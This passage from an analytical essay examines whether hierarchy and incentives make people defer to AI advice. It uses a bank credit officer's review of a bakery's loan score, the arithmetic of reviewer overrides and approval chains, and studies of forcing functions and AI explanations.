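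Dong and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 11% of East Asians worried about harmful AI, compared with 47% of North Americans, which is evidence against a general dislike of AI among East Asians. Low trust and low worry can coexist, because people may expect little benefit from a technology without fearing it.

Defenders of the carry-over view could reply that Japan and South Korea are only moderately hierarchical by Hofstede's measure (China scores 80), and that rich democracies like them tend to have low trust in AI for other reasons. Hierarchy might still make trust higher than it would otherwise be. If so, income or politics can outweigh hierarchy, and a bank would have to consider all three to predict where its staff would defer to AI.

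The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan to play games for money with either another person or an AI, and compared them with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States. In one of the games, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. Americans cooperated less with AI than with people. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both, although the researchers had predicted that they would take advantage of cooperative AI. Participants in Japan also felt much the same about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a human, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans.

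This result suggests that people in Japan apply some of their social norms to AI more readily than Americans do, even though they seem to have a less favourable view of robots. It is not evidence of deference, because someone who splits money fairly with an AI might still ignore its advice. But if those social norms include respect for rank, an AI system backed by a Japanese head office could have considerable authority. A survey of general trust would not reveal this, because the AI in such a survey has no rank.

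In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts of professional emails, and the researchers scored how much of each draft participants kept, with 1 meaning all of it. Americans scored about 0.94 whether or not the draft's style suited their culture. Japanese participants scored 0.90 when the draft was in the indirect style more common in Japan, and 0.87 when it was more direct.

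Americans kept slightly more of the AI's text, the opposite of what the simple claim predicts. The difference is small, and the researchers tested the effect of style within each country, not the difference between countries. Changing the tone of an email is also very different from correcting a mistake. But the result illustrates how hierarchy could reduce reliance on AI. Someone who worries about how a senior reader will take an email has a good reason to rewrite a draft that sounds too blunt, and she is then deferring to her superior rather than to the AI.

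Neither experiment included South Koreans or gave people wrong advice that they could have rejected. Together with the surveys, the experiments are evidence against using hierarchy as a simple predictor of trust in AI, but they don't show whether Japanese or Korean employees would accept a wrong recommendation from a system their employer had endorsed.

### What a country's score says about a branch

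Even if hierarchical countries did rely on AI more, hierarchy might not be the reason. Emerging economies differ from advanced ones in income and in how familiar people are with AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced economies, and 50% had some AI training, compared with 32%. Kiss and Rosa-García found that democracy scores could account for 49% of the national differences in acceptance, and that adding three measures of AI knowledge and training raised this to 88%.

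Adjusting for familiarity can also overcorrect. People who trust AI are more likely to use it and to take courses in it, so familiarity is partly a result of trust. If respect for authority made people trust AI, and trust made them use it, holding their use constant would hide some of the effect of respect for authority. Without an experiment, it is very hard to know which adjustment is right.

The small number of countries limits how much any statistical adjustment can do. Kiss and Rosa-García's study has 47 countries, far more than the seven in the study by Cerar and her colleagues, but its full model has 11 predictors, or about four countries for each. Comparisons of two countries are even more limited. China and Germany differ in many ways, and any of them could explain a difference between their students.

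Online surveys may also exaggerate the difference in trust between rich and poor countries. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among people who were younger, had been to university or earned more. In countries where fewer people are online, those who answer internet surveys are more likely to belong to these groups, so the survey could overstate trust in emerging economies even if it matched each country's age and sex mix. Some international samples are much less representative than this one. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) surveyed 3,260 people in 20 countries but analysed only the 1,921 who gave complete answers, whose average age was 26.

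Even a perfectly measured national average would be a poor guide to a particular branch. Yankouskaya and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much of the variation in people's willingness to use AI lies between countries. In their model, lasting differences between people, including those that come from their countries, account for 52% of the variation that remains after adjusting for individual traits. The other 48% has a fixed variance of 3.29 in a model of this type, so the lasting differences have a variance of 3.29 × 0.52 ÷ 0.48, or about 3.56. Differences between countries account for 0.54 of that 3.56, or about 15%.

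The other 85% of the variation is between people in the same country. Suppose two countries' average willingness differs by one standard deviation of country averages, which is a large gap. A randomly chosen person from the more willing country would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the other only about 62% of the time.

A branch's staff are not a random sample of their country, because people choose where to apply and banks choose whom to hire. People who hate taking orders may avoid banks, and a bank that punishes dissent will probably lose the officers who dissent most. Two branches on the same street can also have very different managers. A bank that wants to know whether its credit officers feel able to contradict their superiors would learn more from asking them anonymously than from their country's score on Hofstede's scale.

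### Separating culture from incentives

Even if the bank found that officers in its more hierarchical branches accepted more wrong scores, it couldn't tell whether upbringing or fear of punishment was responsible, because societies that teach people to obey often also punish them for disobeying.

The bank could separate them by changing the officers' incentives but not their country. It would give officers in several countries the same files, including some with wrong scores that a careful officer could recognise. For a random half of the files, the officer's manager would see whether she had followed the score. For the other half, her decision would be private and a bonus would depend only on whether it was right.

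In an invented example, officers in hierarchical branches accept 40% of the wrong scores when their managers can see their decisions, and officers in flatter branches accept 25%. If the rates in private are 22% and 20%, most of the 15-point gap comes from what officers expect their managers to do. If the private rates are 35% and 20%, the gap is still 15 points, and respect for authority becomes a much better explanation.

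The files would have to be equally difficult in every country, to avoid repeating the mistake of asking Japanese students about Marilyn Monroe. The bank should also ask each officer how far she accepts unequal power and compare officers within the same country. This would avoid most of the problems with national income, politics and survey samples, and the study wouldn't need dozens of countries.

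The bank could test whether officers defer to AI as they would to a boss by attributing the same advice to the AI system in some files, to a colleague of equal rank in others and to a senior manager in the rest. Schultze and Chen suggest similar changes to the rainfall task, such as giving the adviser a higher status or letting a real adviser see whether the participant took the advice. If officers who accept unequal power were more likely than other officers to follow the senior manager, but no more likely to follow the AI, their respect for authority would not have extended to the AI.

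Officers would have to believe that their private decisions were really private, which may be hardest in the branches where they fear their managers most. Years of punishment could also leave a habit of agreeing that lasts after the punishment stops, and in a short experiment this would look like culture. The bank could check for this by following officers who transfer between countries, since they keep their upbringing but get a new manager. If an officer moved from Seoul to Sydney and within a few months was overriding the system as often as her new colleagues, her earlier deference probably came more from her old manager than from her upbringing. But people who volunteer to work abroad are unusual, so the bank would learn more from transfers it chose itself.

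## When following the AI is a mistake, and how errors pass up a chain of approval

An officer who moves from Seoul to Sydney and learns to override the AI system as often as her new colleagues do may make worse decisions. This depends on how accurate the system is, how accurate she is, and how well she can tell which of them is right on a given file.

### When the AI is the better judge

In some fields, AI systems are now much more accurate than the people who might check them. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%.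 On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The test was closer to a consultation than to an exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, explains that the physician or AI system starts with only part of the case and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case supplies the answers.

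A hospital would be giving these physicians bad advice if it told them to trust their own judgement when they disagree with the system about a hard case and have no other clue as to who is right. The system was wrong in 17% of the cases. Let's generously assume the physicians got all of those right. Their other correct answers (19% of cases) were then on cases the system also got right, which leaves 64% of cases where only the system was right. So when exactly one of them had the right diagnosis, it was the system at least 79% of the time (64 ÷ 81). The same calculation for the emergency cases gives at least 73%.

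This result doesn't show that hospitals can stop checking the system. The physicians were generalists, and *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that specialists or teams from several disciplines usually handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

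The simulation also removed a reviewer's main advantage, which is the chance to notice something nobody has recorded, as the credit officer did with the roadworks. The physicians and the system could get information only from the same written case. But that advantage would have to be large to make up for a gap of 33 or 47 points, and the gap may well grow. IT之家 reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying AI models, which companies replace every few months.

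### How much a reviewer can add

A simpler example shows how much there is to gain from a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer, working alone, is right in 75%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. In 10,000 cases, we should expect these numbers:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
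|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is right | 6,750 | 750 |
| The reviewer is wrong | 2,250 | 250 |

They disagree in 3,000 cases, or 30%, and the AI is right in three quarters of those. A reviewer who always follows the AI is therefore right 90% of the time, while one who overrides it whenever she disagrees is right 75% of the time, the same as without the AI. If she could tell who was right each time they disagreed, she would reach 97.5%. A procedure for choosing between their answers can therefore add at most 7.5 percentage points to the accuracy of always following the AI. It can't catch the errors in the other 2.5% of cases, because the reviewer and the AI agree on the wrong answer and no disagreement alerts anyone to the mistake.

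She can easily lose that gain by overriding the AI when it is right. Suppose she overrides it in 60% of the 750 cases where only she is right, and in 10% of the 2,250 where only the AI is right. She corrects 450 errors and introduces 225, which raises her accuracy to 92.25%. If she instead overrides 20% of the 2,250, she introduces 450 errors, which cancel her corrections and leave her at 90%.

When an officer and the AI disagree about a file, the AI is right three times as often as she is. Her overrides therefore reduce errors only if she is more than three times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Individual reasons can be tested fairly exactly in the same way. In these disagreements, a reason for overriding the AI is good enough if it is more than three times as likely to be present when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The officer is then more than 50%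 sure that the AI is wrong, which is also the threshold for an officer whose manager blames her equally for wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it. Five months of roadworks followed by a recovery probably pass this test, since they explain the bad figures and the AI has no data on them, but a feeling that the baker is honest probably doesn't.

An officer without such a reason should follow the system, even though she will be wrong in a quarter of the cases where they disagree.

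These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If an AI recommends sending a patient home and the doctor suspects a heart attack, the AI may well be right in three out of four such cases. Admitting the patient is still better if missing a heart attack is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital.

The limit of 7.5 points also depends on the officer and the system making errors independently. If they find the same files difficult, perhaps because both learned from the same past loans, they will more often be wrong together. With 600 shared errors instead of 250, the most she could add falls to 4 points. If she knows things the system doesn't, they may share fewer errors than chance would produce, and the limit rises towards 10 points, the system's entire error rate. So a bank gains more from a reviewer who has visited the bakery than from one who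 reads the same data as the system, even if both reviewers are right 75% of the time.

Experiments suggest that people seldom capture much of this potential gain. A 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in Hill's *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform whichever of them was better alone, though results varied between tasks. Hill points out that it matters which comparison an organisation makes. A bank can truthfully report that its officers do better with the AI than without it, even if they would do better still by accepting every score.

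### Better AI and less effort

If reviewers know that an AI is usually right, they may stop looking for its mistakes. Dell'Acqua made this argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), using a model and an experiment.

In the model, a reviewer can always find the right answer, but doing so takes effort. She makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than the cost of checking, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. Suppose that cost is 0.2. An AI that is right 75% of the time leaves a 25% chance of error, so she checks every file and gets them all right. An AI that is right 85% of the time leaves a 15% chance, so she checks nothing and gets 15% wrong. A better AI has reduced her accuracy from 100% to 85%. (In the full model, the AI is surer about some candidates than others, so she checks the doubtful ones.)

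The reviewer is better off with the better AI. She gets 0.85 of the value of right decisions with no effort, compared with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after subtracting the effort of checking everything. An employer who wants accurate decisions and doesn't feel her boredom is worse off. But if the employer pays for her hours, it may also prefer to accept some errors.

A bigger limitation is Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that a careful reviewer is always right. The AI in the model can therefore never outperform an attentive person, so people who underrate it do no harm. This is clearly unrealistic for the physicians who were right in 36% of the hard cases with reference materials to hand, though it might be realistic for spotting a typing error.

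Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online platform to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only by ability in mathematics. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

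| The recruiter's AI | Decisions that were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| Right almost always | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, which could very easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the gap was 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant.

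The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the image of people falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI changed people's behaviour, since recruiters who had it spent half as long again on each application. They may have been responding to the instructions, which said the weaker AI made "some mistakes" on close calls and the 85% AI made only "a few".

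Recruiters with the 85% AI could have been right about 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. They must therefore have overridden correct recommendations in at least 11% of applications. Inattention can't explain this, since a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without looking would have done better. Almog's freelancers also scored below their AI.

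Experience seems to have helped recruiters improve on a mediocre AI but to have made them worse at using an excellent one. With the nearly perfect AI, recruiters who considered themselves experienced in hiring gained 11 points, while the others gained 17, probably because they interfered with it less. With the 75% AI, the experienced recruiters gained 3 points and the others gained almost nothing.

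Dell'Acqua's figures give firms little reason to buy a lower-quality AI, though he suggests that they might sometimes do better with one. A firm that replaced the 85% AI with the 75% AI would have gained at most one point while paying recruiters for much more of their time, whereas telling them to follow the better AI would have gained it about 11. Reduced effort matters more when recruiters know something that the AI doesn't, because then nobody uses that knowledge. Their effort may also fall further over months of correct recommendations, which an experiment lasting about an hour cannot show.

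### Three signatures on one file

Organisations often respond to the risk of a careless reviewer by adding another reviewer above her. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, and three people must approve each one in turn. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors that reach her, 125 remain. But if the first catches half and the other two defer to the earlier approvals, each catching only one in ten, 405 remain.

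| AI errors remaining | All three check independently | The second and third defer |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the first reviewer | 500 | 500 |
| After the second reviewer | 250 | 450 |
| After the third reviewer | 125 | 405 |

In the second case, the two senior reviewers together catch 95 errors instead of 375. The bank would do better to drop the third reviewer and have the second check properly, which would leave 250 errors uncaught.

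Each signature looks like new evidence to the next person in the chain, but it is evidence that a recommendation is right only if the signer might have refused to sign a wrong one. Suppose the odds that a recommendation is right start at 9 to 1. A careful reviewer who signs every correct recommendation and half of the wrong ones doubles those odds, so three such signatures raise them to 72 to 1. A deferential reviewer signs every correct recommendation and nine out of ten wrong ones, so her signature raises the odds by only about a ninth. One careful signature and two deferential ones raise the odds to about 22 to 1.

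A regional director who sees three signatures and assumes three independent checks will think that about 1.4% of the approved files are wrong, when the true figure is about 4.3%. The signatures look the same whether or not the checks were independent. She might later cite the signatures as proof that the bank supervises its AI closely.

An error can pass up the chain even when no reviewer is lazy or timid. The second reviewer sees one signature and reasonably thinks the chance of an error has fallen from 10% to about 5%. If an hour of checking is worthwhile at 10% but not at 5%, she signs without checking. The third assumes the second did check, puts the chance at under 3% and has even less reason to look. The first reviewer may also relax because two more experienced people will see the file after her, and then the file can collect three signatures without anyone having examined it.

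Hierarchy makes this worse if people find it hard to question what a superior has signed. Even if people don't defer to AI as they would to a boss, a boss who signs its recommendation puts his authority behind it. Suppose the head of credit glances at the bakery's score, approves a refusal and passes the file down to the officer to complete. The officer might have overridden the software, but now she would have to contradict her boss. If the pay-cut experiments are a guide, a wrong recommendation should be harder to correct once a superior has adopted it. An organisation could then have a serious problem with deference even if none of its staff deferred to the AI itself.

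Urging all three reviewers to be stricter can also create errors, because they may reverse some of the 9,000 recommendations that are right. Suppose that each reviewer catches half of the errors but also wrongly reverses 5% of the sound recommendations that reach her, and that nobody restores them. The chain then corrects 875 errors and creates about 1,280 new ones, so the bank would make fewer mistakes with no reviewers. The chain corrects more errors than it creates only if each reviewer wrongly reverses less than about 3.4% of the sound recommendations she sees. Reviewers who can't meet that standard shouldn't be able to reverse a recommendation alone, though they could still ask someone to look at the file again.

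### Oversight by clinical teams

Many proposals for supervising AI rely on a "human in the loop", a person who can step in before a decision takes effect. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper by the policy researcher Deborah Morgan and her colleagues, objects that hierarchical teams, not individuals, often make the most serious decisions in public services.

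Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, examined what this means for hospitals in England and Wales. They used a framework by the political economist Elinor Ostrom for describing the rules people actually follow in an institution, including unwritten ones. A named consultant is responsible for each patient admitted to hospital, but junior doctors do much of the work. The consultant supervises them largely by asking questions. A junior who recommends a treatment has to explain what she considered, how she reasoned and where she is unsure.

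This questioning could make a second signature worth having. A consultant who asks why the junior ruled out a blood clot may discover that she never considered one. If the junior is passing on an AI's diagnosis, she may be unable to answer, because she didn't do the reasoning. That would be a good reason for the consultant to examine the patient himself, but if he is busy he might accept "the system ruled it out" as an answer. Morgan and colleagues warn that deference to algorithms could lead teams to close off options too early.

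Questions also mostly go from senior staff to junior staff. Research that Morgan and colleagues cite describes an "authority gradient", a difference in status that can stop junior staff from sharing opinions and even facts with their seniors. A junior who knows that the AI had an out-of-date blood test may keep quiet once the consultant has agreed with its diagnosis. The consultant then doesn't learn that the test was out of date, even though he is supervising her well by the usual standards.

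Morgan and colleagues also worry about how doctors learn to supervise. Juniors learn this by doing the work under observation. If an AI takes over some of that work, they may become consultants who have never done the task they are supposed to check. Specialists who understand the software could help, but a 2022 NHS report that the paper cites found that few of them held senior posts and that the health service paid them on administrative and clerical grades. Someone on a clerical grade may struggle to tell a consultant that he is trusting the software too much.

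This analysis of how hospitals work is based mainly on existing literature, and the researchers call for empirical studies. It gives good reasons to think that a team's oversight differs from an individual's, but it can't show whether teams catch more of an AI's errors. A team that asks real questions could do much better than one doctor alone, since its members know different things about the patient.

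### How caveats drop out on the way up

The authority gradient concerns facts that people keep to themselves, but facts can also be lost when everyone is trying to pass them on. As a recommendation passes from one document to the next, the assumptions, doubts, conditions and dissent that matter to the decision can weaken or disappear. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, calls this "qualification attrition".

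In one of Hill's examples, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A performs best, provided demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, the executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Each person who shortened the text may have done so reasonably, and the AI's summary may have been accurate, but the executive doesn't know that the recommendation depends on one supplier.

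Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between what a person needs to know to approve something responsibly and what she can find out, understand and challenge when she approves it. A short report needn't create this gap, since it can mention the supplier in one sentence, and a long report can easily create it by burying the condition on page 60. The gap also doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain how the AI works. An opaque system may come with a clear account of where it fails, and summaries of an explainable one may leave out its limitations.

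In the bakery's case, the officer might write that the score is high because takings fell during roadworks, and that they have since recovered. Her manager might shorten this to "high-risk score, takings fell last year", which is true. The regional director would then see a score and a fact that seems to confirm it. But the fall in takings probably contributed to the score, so she would be counting the same evidence twice.

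Hill warns more generally that analyses can seem to corroborate one another when they share data or a premise. If the bank asked a second AI to review the score and gave it the same accounts, its agreement would be little evidence about the roadworks. Hill proposes that, when a situation is ambiguous, one challenge from someone with independent grounds reduces the risk more than several further outputs based on shared premises, as long as the challenge reaches the person who decides. A phone call to the bakery would count as independent, but asking the same model to argue the opposite case might not.

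The most damaging caveat to lose may be one about the whole system rather than a single loan. Suppose the people who tested the bank's AI warned that it was unreliable for businesses with a temporary fall in takings, but the warning never reached the board. By approving the system, the board would have authorised thousands of wrong scores. Officers could correct some of them, but each would have to discover the problem herself, and the bank might well mistake their overrides for a failure to follow procedure.

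Hill's theory also implies that adding another approval does little good if the approver lacks the necessary information or can't act on it. The regional director could be free to reverse the bakery's refusal but sign it anyway, unaware that anything was wrong with it. But passing on every doubt would make approval impossible, and a manager who receives 30 caveats with each file will probably stop reading them. Someone has to decide which caveats could change the decision, and a junior officer may be reluctant to claim that hers can.

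Hill makes clear that this theory has no data behind it yet. The problem isn't specific to AI, since people were shortening each other's reports long before computers, but AI can produce more summaries, faster, and make them look complete. Hill suggests comparing successive versions of a recommendation to see which conditions survive, then asking the people who approved it to state its main grounds and limits. Researchers could also keep the analysis the same and vary only whether its caveats reach the approver. If directors refused the bakery's loan just as often after reading about the roadworks, the bank would gain little from better summaries and would have to find out why its directors ignored what they read.

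## Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's

The credit officer accepted the bakery's score with one click, so the bank has no record of her doubts and nobody above her can weigh them. Several proposed safeguards change what a reviewer must do before accepting an AI's advice. The simplest requires the reviewer to write down her own decision before seeing the AI's score.

Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and push the person to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), medicine and aviation used them before AI advice existed, in the form of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

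### The 2021 experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these steps to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

The researchers tried three forcing steps. Some workers had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. A third group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Each step works against a different reason for following the AI. Answering first stops the reviewer from using the AI's answer as her starting point. The delay reduces the time she saves by accepting the suggestion at once, and the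 button means she no longer sees the suggestion first on every file.

The three steps did about equally well, so the researchers pooled them and compared them with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
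| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance. But workers who used them still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than workers who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

That last result suggests that the steps also led people to override some correct recommendations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. Accuracy on the other questions must therefore have fallen from about 72% to 67%. As a rough estimate from adjusted averages, in every 100 questions the steps gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. A bank that counted only the wrong recommendations its staff caught would miss this loss.

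Workers who liked a design more, or trusted its AI more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by around 20 points.

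### After the first answer

Later research is more mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

One reason may be that people still give the AI's answer a lot of weight after committing to their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants made an independent assessment and then saw the AI's. On average they moved 51% of the way towards it, and further under time pressure. They moved towards the AI's assessment whether this made their own better or worse, although moving halfway towards an adviser's view can be sensible.

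Confidence in one's first answer offers some protection against deferring to the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that someone adopted the AI's answer fell by 42%. A person who would switch 60% of the time at one confidence level would therefore switch about 47% of the time one point higher. The analysis adjusted for whether the first answer was right, which means confidence protected wrong answers too. It covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

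The best case for judging first comes from clinical work in which the AI is used as a second check. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. When they used the AI as a quality check after finishing their own marking, their counts were about four times better on one measure of accuracy than when they had it from the start, and they undercounted much less. Timing alone made no clear difference to how well they marked individual arousals. Many still preferred to have the AI from the start because it made them faster and more confident.

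An organisation can go further and never show the reviewer the AI's answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four medical studies. In one, the AI compared its reading with the doctor's without showing it to them and called in a second doctor if the two differed, and the majority decided. This was the most accurate arrangement for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For heart traces, showing the AI's advice straight away was most accurate (82%). Having the doctor judge first and then see the advice was not the most accurate arrangement in any of the four studies.

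*Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of this tie-breaker procedure. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that they all make errors independently. The final decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

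If the people and the AI are each right 75% of the time, the procedure is right 84% of the time. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, the procedure is also right 90% of the time. It is then no more accurate than the AI alone, and the bank has paid for a second opinion on three files in ten. The procedure prevents people from deferring to the AI because they never see its answer, but it is only worth the money if they are nearly as accurate as the AI or know things that it doesn't.

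### Advice on request

Showing AI advice only on request is a weaker safeguard for people who don't know the answer than for people who feel sure and can ignore the advice. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions, and some could ask an AI for advice. Having this option lowered their accuracy by 17.6 percentage points and made them about 16 points less likely to decline to answer, while their confidence rose sharply. Raising the stakes made no clear difference to the loss of accuracy.

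The paper's title makes clear that this can happen when the advice is wrong, so the loss is weak evidence of what a good system would do. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a bank. An officer who admits she can't judge a file will pass it to somebody who can, but a button that always supplies an answer removes her reason to pass it on.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

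The officer has to give reasons only when she overrides the AI, so with forty files waiting she has a reason to agree with it even if she doesn't trust its score or fear her manager. If she also had to give reasons for agreeing, it would no longer be easier than overriding.

There is little direct evidence for this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the steps that reduce over-reliance. It also appears to cite the 2021 experiment as showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But none of the three steps in that experiment asked people to do this, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

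The time required is easier to estimate. At two minutes a file, writing reasons for 40 files would take the officer 80 minutes. A quicker rule would require a reason only when her first answer differs from the AI's, whichever she finally chooses. If they differ on 30% of files, she would write 12 reasons, which would take 24 minutes. An officer who switched from "approve" to "refuse" would then have to write what changed her mind, and "the score is high" would look like a rather weak reason. But if the system supplies a paragraph explaining its score, she can paste that in.

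### Whether explanations solve the problem

Many people hope that a paragraph explaining the AI's advice would make the other safeguards unnecessary, because the reviewer could spot bad reasoning and reject it.

Several reports, including *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), warned in 2026 that explanations can have the opposite effect. They draw on a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects that address social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should advance to the next round. The screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

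When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion, including a rationale made no clear difference to how often screeners followed its recommendation. When it failed an entry on a matter of judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were just as susceptible as the others. This makes sense if people use rationales as a substitute for checking, since it is harder to check a claim about quality than to look up a fact in the entry.

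The extra compliance didn't improve decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment covering 3,002 decisions, reports that people screened better with AI verdicts than alone, but that adding rationales to the verdicts brought no further improvement. In the newer version that Wright quotes, bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with rationales did not, because screeners who saw rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel would have passed. The benchmark in both versions is the panel's opinion, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

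GPT-4's influence also came mainly from its recommendations rather than its rationales. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, screeners agreed with GPT-4 in about 54% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and in roughly 75% when they could, with or without a rationale. A bank that removed explanations to reduce deference would still be left with most of it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect two errors, rejecting an AI's right advice and accepting its wrong advice. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People therefore became more accurate because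 they followed the AI, which was more accurate than they were, more often. They did not get better at noticing its mistakes. Their overrides introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected, and the most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The bakery's score might meet this condition. If the system displayed "takings fell last year" as its main reason, the officer could see within seconds that the roadworks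 explained the fall.

An AI's explanation can also lead people to override it for the wrong reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant information. These overrides were no more accurate.

### Choosing not to know

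An explanation can help a reviewer only if she reads it, and she may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000. The participants, who numbered 2,512 according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, saw pairs of unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. They could ask to see the reasons for the ratings.

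Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see its explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the scores. Yet in a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The explanation might have revealed that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender. When the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this gap almost disappeared.

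So these participants had a motive besides saving effort. An explanation could have given them an uncomfortable reason to turn down a profitable recommendation, and Chan found that people who did learn of such a penalty overrode the AI more often. This fits the view that rewards explain what staff do. A bank that pays its officers for repaid loans and offers them optional explanations should expect many of the explanations to go unread.

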